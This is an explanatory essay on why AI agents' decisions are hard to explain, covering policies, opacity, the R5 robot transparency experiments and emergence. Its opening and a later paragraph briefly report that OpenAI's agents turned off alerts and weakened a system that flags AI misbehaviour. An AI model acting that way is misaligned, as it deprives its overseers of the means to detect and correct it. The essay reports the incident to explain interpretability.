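# Why the decisions of AI agents are hard to explain, even for their developers

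## What action selection is and what it means to interpret it

In October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported unwanted actions by its AI agents and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for them (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each step. It may be a warehouse robot, a character in a video game, or a program that writes and runs code on a company's servers. Its developers have its source code, the numbers inside it and the records of its runs, but they often cannot predict what it will do in a new situation or explain why it acted as it did in the past.

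Action selection is the process that determines what an agent does next. Both biologists and engineers use the term. *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) describes it as resolving conflicts between competing behaviours, a task that animals and artificial agents share. The word "selection" does not imply conscious choice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) goes further, arguing that machines only execute processes and do not decide or choose at all. On either view, an engineer has to find out which process ran and what would have changed its result.

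Action selection need not happen in one place. Prescott and colleagues think it plausible that an animal changes from one pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable internal switch, and that the change arises from the nervous system, body and environment together. But they also report a growing consensus that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, specialise in selection. Similarly, an engineer who looks inside an artificial agent for the point of decision may or may not find one.

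### Policies

Engineers describe the outcome of action selection with a policy, which is the rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action or to probabilities over actions. Let the history *h* be the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done up to step *t*, along with any rewards it has received. The policy π is then

π(*a* | *h*) = P(*A*ₜ = *a* | *H*ₜ = *h*),

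the probability that the agent takes action *a* at step *t*, given that history. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies it to agents built on language models. The whole history matters because an agent seldom observes the full state of the world. A camera that faces the door gives no view of the window, and what it recorded a minute ago may still be relevant.

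Suppose a cleaning robot has two possible actions, to keep cleaning or to drive to its charger. After a particular history, its policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to cleaning and 0.1 to charging. A fixed rule is the special case in which one action has probability 1.

The formula describes only behaviour. Two robots with the same π would act alike, on average, in every situation, but their internal workings could have nothing in common. One might choose its actions with a few lines of code, and the other with a calculation that has millions of terms.

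### Rules, networks and language models

In the oldest kind of agent, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as "if the battery is below 20%, drive to the charger; otherwise clean." If someone asks why the robot left the room, the programmer can point to the line of code responsible. Wood and Rebera classify such systems as generally transparent, although a large set of rules can interact in ways that can't be seen from any single line.

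A neural network replaces the rules with a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds into the next layer. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but each new input produces new activations. In the cleaning robot, the first layer would receive the battery level, the light in the room and the amount of dust, and the last layer would output a score for each action.

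Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. A program runs the network on examples or in trial runs, scores its performance, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the score. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the procedure, often millions of times. Developers write the procedure and choose the data and the measure of success, but nobody writes the weights themselves.

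A language model is a large neural network trained mainly by predicting text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token at random using those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5.

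To make an agent out of a text predictor, developers put it in a loop. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) sets out the steps formally. Software first writes the history out as text, for example a set of standing instructions followed by a transcript of past actions and observations. The model then generates a continuation. A parser, which is a small program that searches text for a pattern, extracts an action from it, such as a command to run. If the continuation is malformed and contains no valid action, the surrounding software usually tries again or falls back on a default. In symbols,

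π(*a* | *h*) = P(ψ(*y*) = *a*), with *y* drawn from *q*( · | φ(*h*)),

where φ turns the history into text, *q* is the model's distribution over continuations and ψ is the parser. The probability of an action is therefore the combined probability of all the texts from which the parser would extract it. Some of those texts may contain quite different lines of reasoning before the same command.

Sources differ on what counts as the policy of such an agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* identifies it with the model's weights. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits it into a base model, which governs the choice of tokens, and a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, which governs prompts, memory and the routing of tools. The tools themselves belong to the environment. At each step the agent acts, the environment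 returns an observation, and the history grows. The split seems the better description for explaining an agent's behaviour, because a developer who studied only the weights would miss part of what determines the next action.

### What will it do, why did it do that, and how does it choose?

A developer who wants to interpret an agent may want to predict what it will do in a given situation, explain what caused an action so that they can tell what would have changed it, or understand how the agent chooses in general. Interpretability research, the study of what a system has learned and how its internal workings produce its behaviour, focuses mostly on how the system chooses in general, and uses the findings to help with prediction and explanation.

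*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) makes a related distinction between explaining a mechanism and explaining one instance of its use. It adds that only the mechanism can be explained before a decision, because there is no instance yet, while afterwards a person can ask about both.

A good answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Suppose the cleaning robot selects its actions with a trained network, and its developer tests it through 500 simulated evenings. In every run, the robot drives to the charger once its battery has dropped to about 30%. The developer can now predict its behaviour on similar evenings very well, but she cannot say what sends it to the charger, because the room grew dark while the battery ran down in all 500 runs.

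Then the robot leaves a half-cleaned room with 80% of its charge left, just after someone has drawn the curtains. The developer replays the logged sensor readings, changing one at a time. The robot still leaves when she raises the battery reading to full, but it keeps cleaning when she raises the light reading. She has explained this action by showing that darkness caused it and that a lamp would have prevented it. But she does not yet know what the robot would do in a bright room with 5% of its charge left.

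Suppose further tests show that the robot leaves whenever the light falls below a certain level, and that the battery makes no difference. She still can't predict from this general rule whether the robot will leave the room at three tomorrow, because that depends on the curtains, which the rule doesn't cover. If the log of last week's run is missing, she also can't use the rule to work out whether darkness or a dirty light sensor ended that run early. And if the policy were probabilistic, she would know only the odds of each action, even with every sensor reading.

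"Why" is ambiguous in another way. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that people who ask why a decision was made usually want a justification, in terms of reasons, as well as the causes. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know whether the refusal was right. A decision can have a cause but no justification. Darkness caused the robot's trip to the charger, for example, but nothing justified it. A developer who has to repair the machine needs to know the cause first, even if she later owes its users a justification.

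### Opacity as a relation

People often call AI systems "black boxes". Much of the discussion of this opacity draws on a more careful definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time *t* if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the definition to AI and stresses that opacity is relative to a person and concerns what that person knows. The same network may thus be less opaque to an engineer than to a user, or opaque to the engineer one month but not the next. The paper adds that many explanations of one system can be equally legitimate without being equally useful to a given person.

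Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what function it has, or whether its result is correct. It is also unclear how finely to divide the process. A scientist can know every step of a simulation if it is divided into a few large steps. If the steps are single additions, there are far too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each of them is relevant. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. A developer can list all the layers of an eighty-layer network but cannot follow its billions of multiplications, hardly any of which matter individually.

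Much of this trouble disappears if we state which question the person wants to answer. A system is then opaque to a person, for a given question, if she cannot answer that question even with access to the system. After the replay, the cleaning robot's developer can explain why it left the room that afternoon but not how it chooses in general, so it remains opaque to her only for the second question. Beisbart warns against tying relevance to a person's interests, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. Naming the question seems to avoid this problem, since whether she can answer it does not depend on whether she cares. Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This makes opacity a matter of degree, which fits well with defining it relative to a question,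 because some questions are difficult but still possible to answer.

Humphreys also defines a stronger condition, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if, given her nature, it is impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are of this kind, because they are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce. Wood and Rebera similarly separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice if, for example, it has too many connections for anyone to examine before a retrained version replaces it. They regard virtually all systems that learn from large datasets as opaque in both ways, to developers as well as users, though the definitions alone don't establish this.

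### Which forms of opacity affect developers

Jenna Burrell's influential paper *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning by their source. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the workings of a system from outsiders. The second is lack of skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way humans reason. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a philosophy blog post, treats this mismatch as a variant of the opacity Humphreys described, and mildly criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself.

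The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure would end secrecy, and training people would make up for lack of skill. Neither helps a developer much if she already has the code and can read it, though a firm that builds its agent on another company's model without receiving the weights does face secrecy. A developer with full access still faces the mismatch. The robot's developer can print the weight that connects unit 12 to unit 40 and see that it is 0.37, but she will not find an instruction to leave when the room is dark, because that behavior arises from many weights together and no single weight represents it. This is not a lack of skill in the ordinary sense. Wood and Rebera point out that people who are competent to understand a system in principle may still be unable to do so because it has too many parts.

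*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* is more hopeful, and argues that a system that can give explanations could address both lack of skill and the mismatch. The explanations would help a developer only if they matched the process that produced the action, and she would have to check that separately.

Access to a system is different from understanding it. A person has access if she can inspect the system's code, weights, activations and logs. She understands the system with regard to a particular question if she can use what she finds to answer that question. Humphreys borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, but its owner would have no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A complete record of a network's activations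 presents the same problem. Prescott and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain modelling, where a simulation may match so much biological detail that scientists end up with two systems they understand poorly, one natural and one artificial.

Developers can also understand a decision without full access to the system. The developer who traced the robot's departure to the curtains did so by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, without looking at any weights. OpenAI had much more information about its agents in October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company's account of what the agents had considered before they acted, but also its statement that it could not yet satisfactorily explain the behaviour.

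## Why readable rules can still produce behaviour that is hard to read

Even agents built without machine learning can be hard to explain. Engineers have built robots from short rules that anyone can read, and still found it hard to tell from a robot's behaviour which rules were producing it. The rules respond to the surroundings and interfere with each other, so the behaviour can follow a pattern that none of the rules describes.

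### Robots built in layers

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts, for sensing, planning and execution. The robot would build a model of the world, work out a plan, and only then move. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) explains why this worked badly in complex surroundings. A robot has to move around to find out what is there, so it cannot finish its model before it starts moving, and things may change faster than it can replan.

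Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed an alternative, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He divided the control system into layers that each handle a whole task. An earlier version of the paper, from 1985, lists them from the bottom up: avoiding objects, wandering, exploring, building maps, and so on up to reasoning about how objects behave. Each layer consists of simple modules that run at their own pace and exchange small messages. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's output, but the lower layer keeps running.

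*Subsumption architecture*, a set of notes from the University of Auckland, defines suppression as blocking a signal and replacing it with another. Its example is an imaginary robot that clears rubbish from the floor. The lowest behaviours start the motors and make the robot wander at random. Above them, one rule makes it go backwards when its front touch sensor meets something, and another makes it go forwards when its rear one does. If the robot wanders into a gap only slightly longer than itself, it will back up when it touches the wall ahead and drive forwards when it touches the wall behind, and it may keep doing this for a long time. A visitor might think the robot was guarding the gap, although it has no rule about gaps.

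### Drives and priorities

Brooks's robots could cross difficult terrain on insect-like legs. But Wortham and colleagues point out that the robots could respond only to what their sensors detected at that moment, and had no way to concentrate on one goal or carry out a long sequence of steps. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, drew on studies of animal behaviour to develop POSH ("parallel-rooted, ordered slip-stack hierarchical") plans. At a time when not everyone favoured hierarchies, Bryson reported in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that a reactive system organised as a hierarchy outperformed fully parallel ones in a simulated world with many conflicting goals.

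A POSH plan begins with a small set of drives, which are roughly the robot's possible goals. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, which is a condition that must hold before the drive can run. Several times a second, the planner checks the conditions and runs one drive. Let *p*ᵢ(*t*) be the priority of drive *i* at time *t*, and let *r*ᵢ(*t*) be 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The active drive is then

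*d*(*t*) = arg max *p*ᵢ(*t*), taken over the drives with *r*ᵢ(*t*) = 1.

The planner picks the highest-priority drive whose condition holds. Each drive has a hierarchy of smaller steps, which end in actions such as turning by a fixed angle. If a higher-priority drive becomes available, it can interrupt these steps before they finish.

Instinct, the planner that Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson wrote for cheap robots with little memory, follows this scheme and adds to it. It stores the progress of each drive so that the robot can resume where it left off. Priorities can change while the robot is running, and a sensor's threshold can shift after an interruption, which stops the robot dithering. The same sensor readings can therefore lead to different actions at different times, and someone who sees only the robot and its surroundings cannot tell why.

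### The R5 robot

R5 is a low-cost robot on tracks that runs an Instinct plan. Its task is to search a space for people, as a rescue team might need it to after a building collapses. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes its six drives. The order and conditions in this table come from that paper, but the priorities in the last column are made up for the example that follows.

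| Drive | Condition that releases it | What the robot does | Made-up priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is near, and the robot is not busy confirming that a human is there | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery | Starts at 0, rises by 5 a minute |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits | 60 |
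| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles | 50 |
| Detect Human | The robot has moved some distance since it last confirmed a human, an obstacle is close ahead, and a sensor picks up body-like heat | Moves and flashes coloured lights so that a person will move in front of it | 40 |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors at the corners detect something very close | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side | 30 |
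| Roam | The robot is not sleeping | Drives around, turning to avoid obstacles | 10 |

Sleep heads the list, although its priority starts very low and climbs until the robot has slept.

Suppose, in an invented run, that "near" means within 30 centimetres, the corner sensors react at 10 centimetres, and no people are around. R5 starts moving in the middle of a room. Moving So Look runs briefly to start the head scanning, then its condition no longer holds and Roam takes over. A minute later the robot comes near a wall. The condition for Sleep now holds, but Sleep has a priority of only 5, so Roam keeps running and turns the robot away.

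After three minutes, Sleep has reached a priority of 15, which is higher than Roam's 10. But the robot is out in the open, so the condition for Sleep fails and Roam continues. At four minutes, Roam happens to take the robot towards another wall, and one corner gets within 10 centimetres of it. Emergency Avoid has a priority of 30 and Sleep has 20, so the robot reverses and turns until it is 20 centimetres from the wall. The corner sensors are now clear, the condition for Sleep still holds, and Sleep has a higher priority than Roam, so R5 shuts down. When it starts up again, Sleep is back at 0 and Roam takes the robot away from the wall.

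Someone watching R5 would see it ignore a wall when it is fresh, then later cross the room to another wall, back into position beside it and go quiet. After seeing this several times, they would probably conclude that R5 looks for a wall when it needs a rest. R5 has no rule for this. Roam steers the same way whether Sleep is at 5 or 55, and it turns the robot away from obstacles. R5 always rests near obstacles because its designers allowed it to sleep only there, so that nobody would trip over it in an open space.

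The mistake could lead the observer to predict R5's behaviour wrongly. In an empty sports hall, a robot that sought out walls would drive straight to one as its need for sleep grew, but R5 would wander until it happened to come near one, and it might run its battery flat first.

### Guessing a mechanism from its behaviour

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with nothing but sensors, motors and wires. One such cart has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and more light makes a motor turn faster. If each sensor controls the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. The first cart looks timid and the second looks aggressive, although they differ only in which motor each sensor controls.

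Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" holds that building a structure that behaves in a certain way is much easier than working out the structure from the behaviour, as summarised in *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page by a programmer who simulated the carts. *How does this relate to Minds and Machines?*, a short commentary on the book, gives two reasons. Many mechanisms behave identically, so an observer who can't look inside has almost no way of knowing which one is producing the behaviour. Reasoning from examples to a rule also takes longer than working out what a known rule will do. Braitenberg added that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it, as quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015).

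These were thought experiments, so they don't measure how much harder the analysis is. But R5 illustrates the problem. If we gave it a seventh drive that steered it to the nearest wall whenever Sleep was high, its behaviour in a small pen would change little, because walls are never far away there.

A developer is better placed than Braitenberg's observer because she knows the wiring, but she may still have to infer which part of it caused what she saw. R5 stops moving when it sleeps, when its motors are overloaded, and when it scans. From across the room, she would have to guess why it had stopped.

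In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of that complexity comes from the beach. The ant may simply be heading home and going around whatever is in the way.

To predict R5's path, a developer would need to know its surroundings as well as its rules, just as the cleaning robot's developer needed to know about the curtains. R5's plan contains no map of its pen, which at one demonstration held a yellow rubber duck and a blue bucket. Even with a map, small differences in a sensor reading or a track's grip could send the robot another way. Wortham and colleagues note that robot designers have long expected they can't exactly repeat a robot's behaviour when it runs a complex control strategy in the real world.

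### What people thought R5 was doing

In 2016 and 2017, the same researchers reported two experiments on how well people understood R5 with and without a live display of its plan. The display, a program called ABOD3, shows each drive as a labelled box that lights up while the drive is running.

For the first experiment, the team divided 45 people into two groups, prioritising similar numbers of programmers and an equal mix of men and women. Both groups watched a video of about five minutes in which R5 moved around a pen and interacted with a researcher, but only one group's version included the display. Participants then explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy without knowing which group it came from. The team later dropped the question about stopping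 because people had understood it in different ways, which left a maximum score of 6. The group without the display averaged 1.86, and the group with it averaged 3.39 (p = 0.0065).

In the second experiment, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes each. Over three days, the researchers switched the display on and off between periods. Scores averaged 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it (p = 0.0013). The researchers couldn't match the groups beforehand this time, and the people who saw the display were on average eight years younger and included nine science or engineering graduates, against five in the other group. The paper labels the scores as out of 6, but the researchers also write that they reworded the question about stopping and counted it, which would make the maximum 8.

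A similar improvement in two settings is good evidence that the display helped, but the scores may partly measure how well people read labels. Someone who saw a box called "Detect Human" light up could have copied the robot's task from the screen. The scoring also relied on one person's judgement, which no second marker checked.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the online experiment, 68% of people without the display and 74% of those with it said they understood the robot's objective, even though the two groups' scores were very different. In Bristol, the figures were 50% without the display and 89% with it.

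Some of the wrong answers were elaborate. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier account of the online experiment, quotes several from science and engineering graduates who had seen the display. One thought that R5 was making a 3D map and might then throw something into the bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture, and a third that it was trying to identify an abstract picture and work out how to show all of it. The paper suggests that people without an accurate model of the robot build a plausible story from things in its surroundings, and perhaps from what they already know about robots. These observers took things in the pen to be part of the robot's goals, much as someone might attribute the shape of the beach to the ant.

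The question about stopping failed even more clearly. The researchers meant the long pauses when R5 sleeps. The Sleep box lit up during each one, but only one person in the group with the display identified this. In Bristol, the new wording mentioned that all the lights go out, and six people answered correctly.

Later experiments used larger samples and tried a robot that described its own processing aloud. Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that spoken and visual displays improved accuracy, but that accuracy never exceeded 59% in any experiment. (A score of 3.52 out of 6 is also 59%, which suggests that 6 was the right maximum in Bristol.) The talking robot made people who saw it on video much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham wonders whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

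### Whether designers struggle too

The participants in these experiments were lay observers. A minority could program and a few had worked with a robot before, but none had written R5's plan, so their scores are not direct evidence about the people who wrote it.

The same researchers also claim that designers find it difficult to decode their own robots' behaviour just by watching, but there is much less evidence for this. *Robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) makes the claim directly. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) agrees that debugging from behaviour alone gets harder as robots become more complex, even for specialists, but gives no data. *Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019) repeats the point about developers, but most participants in its study had no technical background. *Designing and implementing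 transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) suggests that live inspection would help developers find faults, and acknowledges that this still needs testing.

The best support comes from R5's development. In the Instinct paper, Wortham and colleagues say they designed and debugged the robot's plan within a week. During that time, R5 sometimes drove into obstacles it should have avoided. They couldn't easily reproduce the fault, and they remark that watching a robot is often not enough to find out why its plan has gone wrong. When they watched R5 alongside a live record of the plan, they soon traced the collisions to an interaction between two drives.

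They don't name the drives, but the table suggests how such a fault could arise. Only one drive can run in each cycle, so any drive that ranks above Emergency Avoid can delay it while the robot is still rolling forwards, even though each drive is doing what its author intended.

This is a single case, reported by the people who built the tool that solved it, and they did not compare the tool with other ways of debugging. Still, it shows that people who wrote a short, readable plan could not always explain a failure from behaviour alone. R5 stopped being opaque to them on this question once they had a record of which drives had run.

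### Why the display works

The display works because people divided R5's control system into meaningful units when they wrote it. *A Role for Action Selection in Consciousness* (Wortham and Bryson, 2016) gives this as the reason such planners are easy to inspect, and contrasts them with neural networks, whose units nobody named.

The names have no effect on how the robot behaves. Inside R5, every drive, sense and action has only a number. When the planner runs one of them, it sends out the number and whether the step succeeded, failed or is still in progress. A separate computer looks up the name in a list exported from the designers' drawing of the plan. Without that list, a viewer would see only numbers lighting up.

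R5 runs one drive at a time, so the box that lights up is the drive controlling its movement. If hundreds of units each contributed a little to every movement, highlighting them all would not show which one mattered, even if each had a clear label.

The units also have to be few enough for a person to follow. A plan on R5's small processor can have up to 255 elements, and Theodorou and colleagues note that a plan of this type may call its elements thousands of times a minute. To make this easier to follow, ABOD3 makes elements glow when the planner uses them and then slowly fade. For the experiments, the researchers hid most of the lower levels and showed little more than the six drives.

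Hiding detail leaves some behaviour unexplained. In the invented run, a viewer with the display could reject the theory that R5 looks for walls, because there is no box for finding walls and Roam would stay lit until the robot was already beside one, except when Emergency Avoid ran. But the boxes would not show her why Sleep never runs in the open. To learn that, she would need the condition in the plan and the sensor reading that satisfied it, which Theodorou and colleagues say a developer's tool should let her trace.

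The names also have to be accurate. "Detect Human" runs when R5's sensor picks up heat that could come from a person, and the lights and movements that follow are meant to confirm the detection. An animal moving in front of the sensor would pass the same test. Someone who took the label literally would think R5 could recognise people.

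## What emergent behaviour is and why it resists explanation

R5 rests beside walls because of how its drives, timing and surroundings combine, although nothing in its plan describes walls as resting places. People often call such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and appears in none of their individual rules. The word can become a substitute for an explanation. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère observe in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* that a programmer whose accounting software malfunctions will debug it, but researchers who see something surprising in a society of simulated creatures may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause. Whether emergence hinders explanation depends on the kind of emergence.

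### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a kind of emergence that he thought scientists studying complex systems already relied on. One of his examples is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A system like this, in which every cell follows the same rule and responds only to the cells near it, is called a cellular automaton.

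Some patterns in the game are easy to predict. In a horizontal row of three live cells, each end cell has one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below it have three and come alive. The row is now vertical, and at the next step it turns back. It will therefore be horizontal after any even number of steps, including a million.

The R pentomino, a group of five live cells shaped roughly like the letter R, is much harder. It spreads irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Bedau writes that, as far as we know, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run the game. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

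Bedau calls a large-scale state like this weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulation here means working through what every part does at every step. The external conditions are the starting pattern, anything that enters from outside, and any chance events.

The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau imagines a calculator that works many orders of magnitude faster than a person. It would still have to go through the R pentomino's history step by step. But if someone discovered a formula for the final size, we would learn that this size had never been weakly emergent. Anyone who calls a property weakly emergent is therefore claiming that no shortcut exists, which is hard to establish.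 Bedau allows for weaker versions, such as a property that someone could derive by a shortcut in principle but has to simulate in practice.

Having many parts is not enough for weak emergence. Bedau gives the example of Spreading Life, a variant of Conway's game in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and then never dies. A single live cell grows into a square that expands by one cell on every side at each step, so after 100 steps the square is 201 cells wide. Each cell still depends on its neighbours, but nothing in Spreading Life is weakly emergent because a formula can predict the pattern without a simulation.

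### Strong emergence, surprise and unintended behaviour

The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Gliders don't qualify, because someone who knew the rules of the game and the starting pattern could work out where they would appear. A software agent's actions don't seem to qualify either, because a person with the code, every input, any random numbers and enough time could recompute each one. Bedau remarks that strong emergence "starts where scientific explanation ends", and doubts that it has any role in current science.

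Philosophers use "weak emergence" to mean different things. Chalmers uses it for a phenomenon that is unexpected given the lower-level principles. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes Weak from Strong emergence by whether the emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical. Bedau's definition is the most useful for a developer because it concerns how she could derive a behaviour.

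Emergent behaviour is also different from surprising behaviour. Suppose the programmer of the rule-based cleaning robot types "above 20%" instead of "below 20%", so that the robot drives to its charger even when its battery is nearly full. She will be surprised, but one line of code explains what the robot does. People who have run the R pentomino many times are no longer surprised when it settles after 1,103 steps, but they still have no shorter way to derive that result than running the steps.

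Nor does it matter what the designer wanted. The typing error produces unintended behaviour that isn't emergent, while an animator who programs simulated birds to flock may get exactly the emergent behaviour she hoped for. (AI researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear during training or as models get larger, which is a separate usage.)

### Design, observation and surprise

Ronald and colleagues nevertheless give surprise a central place. They work in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, and they wanted a practical test for using the word "emergence", much as Alan Turing had proposed a conversational test for intelligence. Their journal article on it has the title *Design, Observation, Surprise!* (1999), after the three conditions:

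- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system over time, in another language.
- **Surprise.** The link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The designer and the observer can be the same person. Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and Sipper (2001) stress how long the surprise lasts, or how hard the observer has to work to get from one description to the other.

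Langton's ant passes the test. This simulated ant, named after the computer scientist Christopher Langton, moves on a grid of black and white cells and always faces one of four directions. At each step, it moves forward one cell, turns right if that cell is white or left if it is black, and then switches the cell's colour. On an all-white grid, the first four moves take the ant round a square of four cells, painting each one black. The fifth brings it back to a cell it has already painted, so it turns left and leaves the square.

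Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds what observers call a highway, a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The highway belongs to the observation language, because the design language contains only single moves, turns and colours. Even someone who knows the rules perfectly would not expect them to produce a highway, and Ronald and colleagues accept this as emergence.

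Simulated flocking is a less clear case of emergence. In a program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987, each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding nearby birds, steer towards their average heading, and move towards their average position. The flock can split around an obstacle and rejoin on the other side, although none of the rules describes a flock. Ronald and colleagues write that people in 1987 considered this a clear case of emergence. But the technique has since become so common in computer graphics that one could argue it no longer surprises anyone and so fails the test.

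A mechanical clock is a simpler example of a system that isn't emergent. Its designer uses the language of gears and teeth, and its owner uses the language of the time of day, but the link between the two is obvious to anyone who knows the gears. If one pair slows the motion by a factor of three and the next by a factor of four, the hour hand turns once for every twelve turns of the minute hand. The clock isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because the hour hand turns 30 degrees an hour, so anyone can calculate its future position without simulating the gears. Ronald and colleagues reject a wall-following robot as an example of emergence on similar grounds. An observer who knows that the robot has one behaviour that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles can readily deduce that it will travel alongside a wall.

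One objection to the surprise test is that its result can change while the system stays the same. Reynolds's birds, for example, still follow the rules they followed in 1987. Bedau leaves accounts based on surprise out of his classification because they are subjective, which seems right for a scientific theory of emergence. This subjectivity matters less for studying opacity, which also depends on who is asking and what they want to know. The surprise test shows roughly whether a person can currently connect the rules to the behaviour, whereas weak emergence concerns whether there is a shorter connection to find.

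### From emergence to opacity

An argument that emergent behaviour must be opaque could run as follows:

1. The behaviour depends on many interactions between the parts of the system and its surroundings.
2. As a result, no derivation of the behaviour is shorter than running the system.
3. Explaining the behaviour requires a shorter derivation.
4. So nobody can explain it, even with full access to the system.

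If this argument works, emergent behaviour can't be explained, but it may still be predictable. Bedau points out that anyone who has the rules and all the external conditions can predict a weakly emergent state with certainty by simulating the system. A developer can do something similar by testing a copy of her agent, if she knows what the agent will encounter.

### Two parts that fail only together

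The first premise is true of most agents, and interactions cause problems even when there are only two parts. For example, an imaginary delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second. Its sensor detects a box 1.7 metres ahead, its computer takes half a second to process the reading, and then the robot stops instantly. So it travels 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 metres after detecting the box.

The robot's developers install two updates. One doubles its speed, and the other saves power by doubling the processing time. They test every combination on 100 boxes.

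| Speed update | Power update | Distance travelled before stopping | Crashes in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 × 0.5 = 1 m | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 × 1 = 1 m | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 × 1 = 2 m | 100 |

One developer removes the speed update, sees the crashes stop, and concludes that it caused all 100. Another removes the power update instead, sees the same result, and concludes that the power update caused all 100. Together they have attributed 200 crashes to the updates, although only 100 happened. A third developer installs each update separately on the original robot, sees no crashes, and concludes that neither update is to blame.

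They might divide the crashes between the two updates by averaging over the order of installation. If the speed update comes first, it adds no crashes and the power update adds 100. In the opposite order, the speed update adds all 100. The average is 50 crashes each. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and one advantage is that the shares add up to the right total.

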